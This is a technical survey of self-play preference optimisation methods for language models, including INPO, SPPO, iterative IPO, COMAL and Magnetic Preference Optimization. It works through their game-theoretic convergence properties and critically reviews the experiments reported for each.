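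In one constructed preference game, INPO makes no useful progress until it has drawn a number of samples exponential in 1/τ. More precisely, let n be the batch size and R the number of rounds. If 4n(R + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4τ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy up to round R stays at least a constant distance from equilibrium in the penalised game. With δ = 0.1, the condition holds for n(R + 1) up to about 6,700 at τ = 0.02 and up to about 1.8 billion at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 it never holds, because the right side is about 1.2 and the left side is at least 4.

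The exponential arises because a weak penalty lets the solution depend on very rare responses. The penalised game can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to exp(1/τ). Suppose one response starts with probability exp(−1/(4τ)) and always has a payoff 0.4 higher than the others. The exact solution puts most of its probability on this response, because its odds rise by a factor of exp(0.4/τ). But at τ = 0.01 its starting probability is about 10⁻¹¹, so the algorithm will almost certainly never sample it.

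Nan and colleagues' result applies to a single penalised game, not a sequence of resets. Resetting the reference allows a stronger penalty, which makes each game depend less on rare responses. However, resetting does not by itself reveal the responses that sampling misses.

Nan and colleagues propose deliberate exploration as a remedy. Their algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to produce responses on which the data so far leave the most room for disagreement. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. They prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, but the proof assumes a finite set of policies. The number of preference queries per round also grows with the cube of the round number.

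They tested a simplified version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three rounds of training and three runs per setting. They measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. At the default step size, INPO scored 45.8% and the exploratory method 44.3%. When they made the step size eight times larger and the penalty four times weaker, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the untrained model's 28.6%, while the exploratory method rose to 47.9%. The exploratory method adds both exploration and the stabilising term, so the comparison does not show which one prevented the collapse.

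## Which iterative language-model methods take proximal steps?

Self-play training of a language model usually runs in rounds. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and a loss function moves the model towards the winning responses. Many of these methods also reset the reference policy, but a step is proximal only if the method also keeps updating the opponent between resets, so that the policy becomes a best reply to itself rather than to the model it started from.

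Most methods lack one of these two features. SPPO and iterative IPO reset the reference policy after every round but keep the opponent fixed within each round. INPO updates the opponent every round but never resets the reference policy. COMAL does both. Magnetic Preference Optimization also does both in its theory, but its pseudocode keeps the opponent fixed between resets.

### SPPO and the missing constant

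Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims at the multiplicative weights update. In logarithms, that update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current model and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z exactly would require a sum over every possible response. SPPO assumes that log Z = η/2 and fits the rest by regression:

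E_{y∼π_t} [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)]².

Liu and colleagues restate this loss in an appendix with the sign of the η/2 term reversed, which contradicts the assumption about log Z.

Since P(y ≻ π_t) − ½ is the payoff (Aπ_t)_y, the regression target is the exponent of an explicit mirror descent step. The true log Z is larger than η/2 by log Σ π_t(y) exp(η(Aπ_t)_y). An explicit step increases the KL divergence from an equilibrium with full support by the same amount. This difference is only 0.0004 in the first step of the three-response game with η = 0.3.

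The approximation gets worse as the step size grows. Liu and colleagues set η = 500 when they trained a language model with iterative IPO. Suppose that, at this step size, half of a model's responses win 51% of the time against the model and the other half win 49%. SPPO's target probabilities would add up to 74 instead of 1, so no policy could match them. The policy with the smallest squared error would shift the log-odds between the two groups by 5.7 nats, while the exact update would shift them by 10.

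This shortens the step, but the step remains explicit because the target uses only win rates against the old policy π_t. SPPO therefore has mirror descent's guarantee for the average policy but no guarantee for the current policy.

### Iterative IPO and other ways to remove the constant

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) instead trains a second function to predict log Z. REBEL compares two responses to the same prompt and subtracts one's equation from the other's, which cancels Z.

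Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, also compares pairs, and it doesn't need an estimate of each response's win rate. Let y⁺ be the response that the judge prefers and y⁻ the other one. In the iterative version, both come from π_t and the loss is

E [log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(π_t(y⁺)/π_t(y⁻)) − η/2]².

The policy with the lowest expected loss is proportional to π_t · exp(ηAπ_t), so each round of iterative IPO is an explicit step with the correct normalization. The next round uses the new policy both as the reference and as the source of responses. Online IPO, by Calandriello and colleagues, keeps the original reference and is designed to find the regularized equilibrium.

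Liu and colleagues distinguish these losses from the way a method uses them. Any of the losses can fit a single mirror descent step, including a step in a penalised game. Using them repeatedly on the unpenalised game gives a method that diverges, but the same losses could be used for the inner steps of a proximal method.

### INPO's pairwise loss

INPO starts from the mirror descent update for the penalised game:

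μ_{k+1} ∝ μ_k^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(ηAμ_k).

For a candidate policy π, define

u(y) = log π(y) − ητ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) log μ_k(y).

The update then requires u(y) to equal η(Aμ_k)_y plus a constant. Subtracting the equations for two responses removes the constant:

u(y) − u(y′) = η[(Aμ_k)_y − (Aμ_k)_{y′}].

One could fit this equation by regression, but each payoff on the right is an average over many comparisons. For eight responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 calls to the judge. Zhang and colleagues replaced the right side with a constant:

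E [u(y⁺) − u(y⁻) − η/2]².

The same target, η/2, works for every pair because the judge's choice determines which response comes first. If y wins 60% of its comparisons with y′, the target for u(y) − u(y′) is η/2 in 60% of cases and −η/2 in the other 40%. The average is 0.1η, which is η times the payoff of y against y′.

To check that the two losses have the same minimiser, expand both squares. The term [u(y) − u(y′)]² is the same in each. In the loss with the constant target, the cross term is on average

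−η E[(2P(y ≻ y′) − 1)(u(y) − u(y′))].

Averaging over the opponent's response turns 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1 into 2(Aμ_k)_y. The terms with u(y) and u(y′) contribute equally, and the result is −4η E[u(y)(Aμ_k)_y]. The cross term of the original regression has the same value, because the average payoff of μ_k against itself is zero. The remainder doesn't depend on π.

This proof requires both responses to be independent draws from the current policy μ_k. Zhang and colleagues call that sampling rule crucial, but their experiments depart from it. For each prompt, they drew eight responses, used a tournament of 11 comparisons to find a best and a worst, and trained only on pairs in which the best also won a direct comparison. Selecting pairs this way removes much of the averaging over wins and losses, so the practical version sets larger targets for some pairs than the update prescribes. For example, if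 a response that should win 60% of the time always appears as the winner, its target becomes 0.5η instead of 0.1η.

### Why INPO stops at the regularized equilibrium

The weights ητ and 1 − ητ determine how much each round pulls the policy back to the original reference. When ητ = 0, the reference disappears from the loss, leaving iterative IPO. For any positive ητ, a policy μ that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy

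μ^(ητ) ∝ π_ref^(ητ) · exp(ηAμ).

Raising both sides to the power 1/(ητ) gives μ ∝ π_ref · exp(Aμ/τ), which is the equation for the regularized equilibrium. The step size η drops out, so a smaller step can't remove the bias.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the current policy gets there. If π_τ is the regularized equilibrium, then

KL(π_τ‖μ_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ‖μ_k) + 8C²η².

The first term on the right reflects the penalty's pull, and the second bounds how far a step can overshoot. C is at least 1 and grows if the policies' log-probabilities can differ greatly from the reference's. When the step size falls as 2/(τ(k + 2)), the divergence after T steps is at most of order 1/(τ²T). With a small fixed step, Liu and colleagues' theorem for the inner loop gives geometric convergence to the same point.

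Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps π_ref fixed in every round, and they don't mention resetting it in their experiments. They trained for three rounds with η = 200 and ητ = 1/3, so τ = 1/600. For these values, the theorem's upper bound on the divergence is more than two million nats, even with the decreasing step sizes it assumes.

With such a weak penalty, the bias may be small for short responses. At the regularized equilibrium, a response with a log-probability of −50 nats under the reference could win at most 58% of the time. But long answers commonly fall below −300 nats, where the bound does not limit the win rate. The step size is also about 60,000 times the limit in Liu and colleagues' theorem. In the three-response game, an exact INPO update with these settings would multiply a small error by about 42 in every round.

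Language models probably remain stable at these settings because a few passes over the data don't come close to minimising the loss. Preferences with few cycles would also help, since the instability comes from payoffs that change with the opponent. Either way, the formula for the exact update poorly describes how far the model moves in a round.

### COMAL is INPO with resets

COMAL runs INPO for K rounds, makes the resulting policy the new π_ref, and starts again. The loss doesn't change. Iterative IPO, INPO and COMAL can therefore be written as one algorithm with different reset intervals:

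- If K = 1, the penalty has no effect and the algorithm is iterative IPO.
- If the reset never comes, the algorithm is INPO.
- With a finite K that is long enough for the opponent's changes to matter, the algorithm approximates a proximal step before each reset.

The first round after every reset is thus an iterative IPO round. Later rounds differ because the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference while the judge compares responses from an updated opponent.

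In theory, COMAL resets the reference policy once it has solved the penalised game. In the practical algorithm, K is a setting that can change between outer steps, as can η and τ.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization in theory

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, built a similar scheme from magnetic mirror descent, the method that NashPG's theory also uses. The "magnet" is the reference policy. Each update solves

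μ_{k+1} = argmax_π ⟨Aμ_k, π⟩ − τ KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖μ_k).

INPO measures the slope of the reference penalty at the old policy, while this update includes the whole penalty in the maximisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ_{k+1} ∝ [μ_k · π_ref^(ητ) · exp(ηAμ_k)]^(1/(1+ητ)).

The magnetic version is INPO's exact update with step size η/(1 + ητ) in place of η. With η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the equivalent INPO step size is 0.291, so the two methods are almost the same. INPO's weight on the old policy, 1 − ητ, becomes negative once η exceeds 1/τ, but the magnetic version's weight is not negative for any η.

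For a fixed magnet, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step if η ≤ τ/L², where L bounds how quickly payoffs change with the policy. In a preference game, no entry of A exceeds ½ in absolute value, so L is at most ½ and η can be as large as 4τ. At τ = 0.1, the largest permitted η guarantees a hundredfold reduction in 118 steps, compared with 468 under Liu and colleagues' theorem. The condition also covers the settings of COMAL's experiment on the three-response game, η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, which that theorem does not cover.

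Wang and colleagues then replace the magnet with the current policy every K steps. They prove that if each penalised game is solved exactly, the divergence from the nearest equilibrium of the unregularized game falls until the policies reach an equilibrium. The "linear convergence rate" in their abstract, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, applies only within each penalised game. They prove no rate for convergence to an equilibrium of the unregularized game.

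They also state a convergence theorem for resets after a fixed number of steps K, without giving a minimum for K. The theorem can't hold for every K, because at K = 1 this method also reduces to explicit steps. K must be large enough for the policy to get close to each regularized equilibrium before the next reset.

### The frozen opponent in the pseudocode

The practical algorithm differs from this theory in a way that affects the kind of step it takes. For each prompt, it samples one response from the policy being trained and the other from the reference. It replaces the reference and the opponent together every K steps, so between resets the policy trains against a fixed opponent, π_t.

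With a frozen opponent, the inner steps approach the solution of

argmax_π πᵀAπ_t − τ KL(π‖π_t),

which is π_t · exp(Aπ_t/τ), normalised. This is the explicit step of size 1/τ. Waiting longer before a reset brings the policy closer to that explicit step, whereas in COMAL it brings the policy closer to the proximal one.

Explicit and proximal steps give very different results in the three-response game. With τ = 0.2, the value Wang and colleagues used in their safety experiments, an explicit step from the usual starting policy doubles the KL divergence from the equilibrium, from 0.122 to 0.243. From the same policy, the exact proximal step cuts it to about 0.06. Real training stops before the inner problem converges, which limits the increase, but the step is still explicit.

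Wang and colleagues justify the shared model by the memory it saves, since the algorithm stores only one model besides the one in training. However, the proximal version, which would draw the second response from the current policy as INPO does, would also store only one extra model. If their code follows the pseudocode, their language-model results can be evidence for moving the reference but not for proximal steps.

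Several details come from reinforcement learning. The algorithm uses the judge's preference as the reward and takes several gradient steps per batch instead of solving each update exactly. A variant called MPO-RT subtracts the reference penalty from the reward, much as R-NaD does. The policy faces the same opponent in both variants.

### Five methods on the three-response game

Liu and colleagues compared five of these methods on the three-response game, with η = 0.3 throughout and τ = 0.1 for INPO and COMAL. COMAL ran 200 outer steps of 25 inner steps each, or 5,000 inner steps. One experiment compared COMAL with mirror descent using exact payoffs, and the other used only sampled preferences.

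Iterative IPO behaved like mirror descent and circled the equilibrium without reaching it. SPPO followed a very similar path, as the tiny error in its normalising constant would suggest. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, a full turn takes about 100 rounds and the KL divergence doubles about every 177 rounds. The drift is therefore slow at first, and a test of three or four rounds at this step size would miss the problem.

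Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) was less stable and moved between policies that gave almost all the probability to one response. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so in each round it fits a score to every response, even though no set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves almost all the probability to one response, another response beats it in the next round's data, and the policy then shifts to that response.

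The exact DPO solution is less abrupt here, because no response wins all its comparisons, but it still diverges. Suppose DPO samples pairs from the current policy and resets the reference after every round. Its fitted scores r then satisfy

(Aπ_t)_y = Σ π_t(y′) [1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))) − ½].

When the scores are close together, the bracket is about (r(y) − r(y′))/4. Near the equilibrium, each score is therefore about four times the response's payoff, plus a constant. A round of iterative DPO amounts to an explicit step four times as long as a round of IPO with the same η, so the divergence doubles in about 11 rounds instead of the 177 with IPO.

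INPO converged, but to the biased regularized equilibrium. COMAL reached the unregularized equilibrium in both experiments.

COMAL did this with approximate inner solves. Near the equilibrium, 25 inner steps cover about half the distance to the exact proximal step. Each outer step then leaves 77% of the KL divergence, compared with 19% for an exact solve. At that rate, the divergence falls a hundredfold in 18 outer steps, or 450 inner steps. The experiment ran for more than ten times as long.

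The experiment confirms what the theory predicts for a strong preference cycle, but COMAL may not be the only method that can solve this game. Liu and colleagues describe versions of mirror-prox and optimistic multiplicative weights that also have last-iterate guarantees, but leave testing them to later work.

The table lists iterative DPO among the explicit methods and lists the two versions of Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) separately. It omits Nash Prox, which Tiapkin and colleagues designed to take proximal steps while keeping the original penalty.

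| method | what moves | kind of step | where the current policy goes | guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iterative DPO | reference and opponent together, every round | explicit, using fitted Bradley–Terry scores | cycles between extreme policies | none for general preferences |
| SPPO | reference and opponent together, every round | explicit, with an approximate constant | cycles | average policy only |
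| iterative IPO | reference and opponent together, every round | explicit | cycles | average policy only |
| INPO | opponent every round, reference never | mirror descent in one penalised game | regularized equilibrium | current policy, with a rate |
| COMAL | opponent every inner step, reference every K steps | approximately proximal | unregularized equilibrium | current policy, without an outer rate |
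| MPO, theory | opponent every inner step, reference every K steps | approximately proximal | unregularized equilibrium if K is large enough | current policy, with a rate only for each inner solve |
| MPO, pseudocode | reference and opponent together, every K steps | approaches an explicit step of size 1/τ | can cycle | none for the current policy with a frozen opponent |

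## What happened when resets were tried on language models?

Language models trained with occasional resets have beaten models trained with a fixed reference or a reset every round, at least according to the judge that supplied the training signal. This is reasonable evidence for moving the reference policy but much weaker evidence for proximal steps, because in most of these experiments something else changed along with the resets. In the comparison that best isolates resets, the judge cannot produce preference cycles.

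### The three-round experiments

The first experiments with SPPO and INPO lasted three rounds each and used standard chat benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used INPO to train a model based on Llama-3-8B. It reached a win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. They report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the best earlier online methods, including SPPO.

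SPPO resets the reference every round and INPO never does, but the two methods also use different losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of resets. Both benchmarks compare each model with one fixed opponent, so they don't measure exploitability, which depends on the opponent that does best against the model.

### COMAL on a small model

Liu and colleagues trained for much longer, running INPO and COMAL for up to 42 iterations. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on example conversations. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 instructions, which they split into six parts. Each iteration used one part, so 42 iterations made seven rounds through the collection.

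In each iteration, the model wrote five responses to every prompt. An 8-billion-parameter preference model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, compared them in pairs, and training used only the best and the worst. The same preference model judged the final comparisons, on prompts from AlpacaEval. This setup tests how well each method optimises a given set of preferences, but not whether people would like the results.

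Iterative IPO improved fastest in the first round but then fell behind the other methods, and its responses quickly grew longer. INPO did better but began to decline after five rounds. COMAL continued to improve until the sixth. The table shows how often COMAL beat each of the other models.

| opponent | best checkpoints | last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 74.53% | 74.53% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.56% | 67.83% |
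| IPO, one pass | 68.82% | 65.09% |
| iterative IPO | 55.90% | 54.53% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 55.16% | 58.39% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 51.30% | 56.77% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 51.30% means 413 wins. The standard error is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.8% to 54.8%. COMAL's best checkpoint may therefore be no better than the best INPO checkpoint. Its leads over iterative IPO and the other INPO run are about three standard errors, too large to be sampling noise from the prompts alone. But the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed might give different results.

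The difference between COMAL and INPO is clearer at the last checkpoints, partly because INPO got worse. Against the starting model, the win rate of INPO with η = 500 fell from 73.66% to 68.57%, while COMAL's stayed the same. But COMAL's win rates against the DPO and IPO models fell by about three points, so it was more stable than INPO but not completely stable.

### One reset and a smaller step

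COMAL and INPO with η = 500 shared a training run for the first two rounds. Liu and colleagues saw that INPO made little progress in rounds two to four, so they reset COMAL's reference at the start of round three. This is the only reset they describe, so the experiment covers one outer step and the start of another, and gives little evidence about a long sequence of them.

Liu and colleagues also chose when to reset after seeing where INPO had stalled. This is similar to the timing in theory, where a reset should come when the penalised game is nearly solved. However, a stalled win rate can also mean the model has started to overfit, and they acknowledge that they could not tell which had happened.

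The larger problem is that they also reduced the step size η from 500 to 100 at the same time, to make training more stable. A smaller step late in training often helps by itself. The missing control is an INPO run that reduces η in the same way at the start of round three but keeps its original reference. The run with η = 100 from the beginning is only a partial substitute, because it did not have two rounds of faster training first.

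### Larger models and regular resets

A later version of the paper, published in 2026, has more resets and larger models. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations, again using one sixth of UltraFeedback at a time. Iterative IPO reset the reference every iteration, COMAL reset it every six iterations, and INPO never reset it. COMAL therefore had two resets that could affect training, after iterations 6 and 12.

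On Llama-3, COMAL won 60.25% of comparisons with iterative IPO and 64.22% with INPO, but these figures overstate what resets achieved. Iterative IPO reset every iteration and INPO never reset, yet with η = 500 both deteriorated sharply at the seventh iteration. Liu and colleagues therefore compared COMAL's final model with the other methods' checkpoints from the sixth. COMAL also used η = 500 for six iterations, but then switched to a smaller step, η = 10. The smaller step is a more likely reason than the reset for COMAL's stability, because the other two methods collapsed whether or not they reset.

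They also ran both rival methods with η = 10 for all 18 iterations, which gives better evidence for moving the reference. The one-pass DPO model won 81.49% of its comparisons against this version of INPO, but only 28.57% against this version of iterative IPO. Both used the same step size, so the fixed reference evidently made INPO worse. But iterative IPO avoided the problem without taking proximal steps, so this result supports resets in general rather than COMAL's longer interval between them. COMAL beat the η = 10 version of iterative IPO 62.98% of the time, but COMAL had taken much larger steps in its first six iterations.

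The Qwen2.5 comparison is cleaner because all three methods kept η = 500 throughout, so the runs differ only in the reset interval (K = 1, K = 6 or no resets). COMAL won 56.89% of comparisons with iterative IPO and 57.89% with INPO. Both leads are about four standard errors, even though Liu and colleagues compared COMAL's final checkpoint with the best checkpoints of the other methods. This is direct evidence that an intermediate interval can work best, although it covers only three settings and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

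### Different opponents and different judges

COMAL's advantage depends on the opponent. On Llama-3, COMAL beat iterative IPO directly, but it won 90.43% of comparisons with the starting model, while iterative IPO won 94.16%. Similarly, in the first experiment, INPO with η = 100 lost to COMAL but had a higher win rate against the starting model. If a single quality score determined every win rate, the model that won the direct comparison would also do better against the starting model. An equilibrium policy needs to avoid losing to any opponent, but it doesn't need the largest possible margin against a weak one.

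The advantage over iterative IPO mostly disappears with a different judge. The table shows AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores, which Liu and colleagues obtained with the benchmarks' usual GPT-4 judge.

| starting model | benchmark | before training | iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 25.0 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 43.8 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
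| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 14.7 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 |

COMAL scored higher than INPO in all four rows but lower than iterative IPO in three. Liu and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard measures performance against one fixed opponent, which COMAL is not designed to maximize, and that they tested iterative IPO at its best checkpoint. Both points are fair, but a user who wants high ratings from GPT-4 would have no clear reason to choose COMAL over iterative IPO.

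Models trained with COMAL largely kept their general abilities over 18 iterations, despite a common worry that resets could erode them by removing the fixed reference. Llama-3 scored 77.5 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training with COMAL, compared with 77.0 before training and 71.5 after iterative IPO. With COMAL, it lost about three points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and two on HumanEval, a programming test.

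### A judge that cannot produce cycles

For the larger models, Liu and colleagues replaced the preference model with the average of two Bradley–Terry reward models, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In general, no single Bradley–Terry model can reproduce such an average, but the average can't produce cyclic preferences.

To see this, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the two reward models score response y above response y′, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The judge then prefers y with probability

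P(y ≻ y′) = ½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂).

This is above one half exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂) and σ is increasing, the condition is equivalent to d₁ + d₂ > 0. Response y therefore wins most of its comparisons with y′ exactly when its two scores have the larger sum. These sums rank all the responses in one order, so the majority preferences contain no cycles.

For each prompt, always giving the response with the highest total score is an unregularized equilibrium. If only one response has the highest total, plain mirror descent also converges to it when the steps are small enough. The main theoretical reason to prefer proximal steps is that explicit steps circle around the equilibrium, and that reason does not apply to this judge.

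A simple calculation suggests what exact updates would do instead. Suppose one response has a payoff 0.01 higher than another against every opponent. Each iteration of iterative IPO adds 0.01η to the log-odds of the better response over the other, so 18 iterations add 0.18η. With ητ = ⅓, the value used for INPO, COMAL would add about 0.08η over its three blocks of six iterations, and INPO would approach a limit of 0.03η. Iterative IPO would move furthest towards the better response, followed by COMAL and then INPO. The GPT-4 scores for Qwen2.5 follow this order, but the training judge put COMAL first, which this calculation does not explain.

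The preference model in the first experiment, however, compared two responses directly, so it could produce cycles. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it did. The win rates between the iterative methods' four checkpoints formed no cycle, which is not surprising because all four models had trained on the same prompts and preferences.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization and safety

Wang and colleagues first tested Magnetic Preference Optimization on safety. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, for three rounds on prompts from two safety datasets. A separate model then scored each response, with lower scores for safer ones. The average score on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts fell from 6.37 to −3.76, then −8.96, then −11.38 over the three rounds. On the second dataset, HH-Harmless, it fell from 11.33 to −3.86.

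The trained models also beat the starting model when GPT-4o served as an independent judge. They won 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of comparisons in successive rounds, and the rest were losses or ties. These percentages match counts out of 83 questions, so each has a margin of error of roughly ten points, but the improvement from the first round to the third is still clear.

Wang and colleagues trained one model without self-play on the same number of prompts. It reached a cost of only −4.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF and won 30.1% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They attribute these results to overfitting to a single opponent. They trained another model with a fixed reference policy, and it did much worse than the version that updated the reference periodically. They took this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium.

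The second result shows that moving the reference helped, but there is a simpler explanation than game theory. The penalty ties the model fairly strongly (τ = 0.2) to a starting point that gives unsafe answers. Moving the reference would help just as much if every response had a fixed safety score and the model only had to maximise it. Wang and colleagues describe safety as a single, well-defined dimension, so strong preference cycles are unlikely there. If their code kept the opponent fixed between resets, as their pseudocode does, the successful version took explicit steps anyway.

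They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. Its average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 33.16 to 33.95. Most of the gain came in the first round, before any later reset could have had an effect. The score on one benchmark, MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.

### Step sizes in theory and practice

The COMAL experiments use settings far outside the range for which Liu and colleagues proved that the inner solver converges. Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size, but Liu and colleagues use it for the step size itself. Liu and colleagues set 1/η = 0.002 to encourage larger steps, which confirms that η is the step size and equals 500. With ητ = ⅓, the penalty strength τ is 1/1,500, or about 0.0007.

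The table applies the theorem's limit, η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½), to each setting, assuming ητ stayed at ⅓ when COMAL's step size changed.

| experiment | η | τ | largest η in the theorem | times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 60,000 |
| COMAL, first iterations | 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 375,000 |
| COMAL on Qwen2-1.5B, after the reset | 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
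| COMAL on Llama-3, after the first reset | 10 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 150 |

Larger steps may still converge, but with a factor of 375,000 there is no reason to rely on the theorem. Magnetic Preference Optimization uses much more moderate settings. Its step size starts at 1 and falls towards zero between resets, and the corresponding theorem allows up to 0.8 for τ = 0.2. But that theorem assumes the opponent changes at every step, so it doesn't cover training against a fixed one.

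Training would be very slow if τ stayed within the range covered by COMAL's theorem. With ητ = ⅓, the theorem requires τ to be at least 0.5. At τ = 0.5, an exact outer step changes the log-odds between two responses by twice the difference in their payoffs. If the payoffs differ by 0.1, raising the log-odds of the better response by 50 nats takes 250 outer steps. At six iterations per outer step and the five hours per iteration that Liu and colleagues report for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this would take about ten months.

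As with INPO, training probably stopped far short of minimising the loss. In the first iteration after a reset, the loss with η = 500 sets a target 250 nats above the current log-probability ratio for a pair in which one response always wins. Liu and colleagues trained the small model for only three passes over the data, with a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷.

A reset also matters less when the target is large. With ητ = ⅓, the penalty lowers the target by a third of the change in the log-probability ratio since the last reset, so a change of 15 nats lowers it by 5 nats. With η = 10, the target is only 5 nats and the penalty cancels it, so a fixed reference stops further progress on that pair and a reset allows it to resume. With η = 500, the same penalty only reduces the target from 250 nats to 245. Unless the model moves by hundreds of nats, the three methods in the Qwen2.5 comparison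 therefore train on almost the same loss. INPO and iterative IPO did finish nearly level there, with INPO winning 49.57% of their comparisons. This makes COMAL's clear lead over both harder to attribute to its two resets. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds and a judge whose preferences form cycles would be a much better test.

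## Can a method keep the original reference and still take proximal steps?

Yes, but the method's policies then converge to the regularized equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues penalise distance from both the original reference, which never changes, and the previous outer policy. The moving reference makes training more stable, and the original one limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model.

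### What full resets give up

With full resets, the policy pays only for its distance from the latest reference. Nothing penalises the total distance from the starting policy π_1. Taking logarithms of the exact outer step and adding up T steps gives

log π_{T+1} = log π_1 + (1/τ)[Aπ_2 + … + Aπ_{T+1}] + constant.

Two responses' payoffs differ by at most 1, so their log-odds can change by up to 1/τ in each outer step and by up to T/τ over T steps. If the reference stays fixed, the log-odds at equilibrium differ from the reference's by at most 1/τ.

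The penalties for the outer steps add up to much less than the penalty for the same overall change under a fixed reference. In the earlier game, b beats a 70% of the time and starts 50 nats below it, with τ = 0.1. The policy ends up always answering b, so its KL divergence from the starting policy is 50 nats. But the divergences of the individual outer steps sum to only 1 nat, because each is close to zero while b is rare and once b dominates. The total penalty is therefore 0.1. Under a fixed reference it would be 5, which is more than any improvement in win rate could offset.

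This is a problem if b wins only because the preference model is wrong. Suppose people are indifferent between b and another response, but the model gives b a 55% chance of winning. With a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of b by about 1.6. Ten outer steps with resets multiply them by about 150, and further resets push the policy toward giving only b.

Common practice avoids this risk. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), alignment methods almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as a fixed reference, to keep the model from forgetting what it has learned. The language-model experiments with COMAL had at most two resets that could affect training, so they don't show how far errors would move a model over many resets.

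### Self-play with shared parameters

Most of the theory so far lets an algorithm set the probability of each response directly. A language model's probabilities all depend on the same parameters θ, so changing one response's probability changes others too. Tiapkin and colleagues first study the simplest self-play method for this case, which takes gradient steps to reduce

J(θ; μ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + τ₀ KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

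Here τ₀ is the strength of the penalty towards the original reference. The opponent μ is the current policy, and it stays fixed while the algorithm computes the gradient. After the step, the new policy becomes the opponent.

To estimate the gradient, the algorithm samples two responses, y and y′, from the current policy. Let p be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise, and let h be the amount by which the log-odds of y over y′ exceed their value under the original reference. The estimate, up to a constant factor, is

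[∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y′)] · [½ − p + τ₀h].

A step against this gradient raises the log-odds of the winner until the penalty offsets the judge's verdict.

Online IPO minimises the squared error [h − (p − ½)/τ₀]². Its gradient, with the sampled responses held fixed, is the same expression multiplied by 2/τ₀. Calandriello and colleagues had already shown that the two gradients agree on average. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the gradients agree for every sample, apart from scaling and clipping, so their convergence results also apply to Online IPO.

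### The moving best response

Ordinary gradient descent moves towards the minimum of a fixed function. In self-play, the function changes at every step because the opponent changes. Exploitability in the penalised game is the difference between J(θ; π_θ) and the lowest value that any policy could reach against π_θ. Replacing the opponent shifts both terms, and it can raise exploitability by at most

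½ ‖π_{k+1} − π_k‖ · ‖π_{k+1} − ν_{k+1}‖,

where ν_{k+1} is the best response to the new policy and the norm is the sum of absolute differences in probability.

The second factor depends on the penalty strength τ₀. If the new policy has exploitability E, its distance from the best response is at most √(2E/τ₀). With a weak penalty, the best response can therefore be far away even when E is small.

The proof uses two constants, G and m, to compare this shift with the step's progress. The probabilities change by at most G per unit change in the parameters, and the squared length of the gradient is at least 2mE. For short steps, the shift is then at most G/(2√(τ₀m)) times the progress. The theorem assumes τ₀m ≥ G², so the shift is at most half the progress.

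This condition is very strict. For a game with three responses equally likely under the reference, the paper's constants require τ₀ to be at least about 13. A penalty that strong lets the odds between two responses change by no more than 8%, so the equilibrium is almost the same as the reference.

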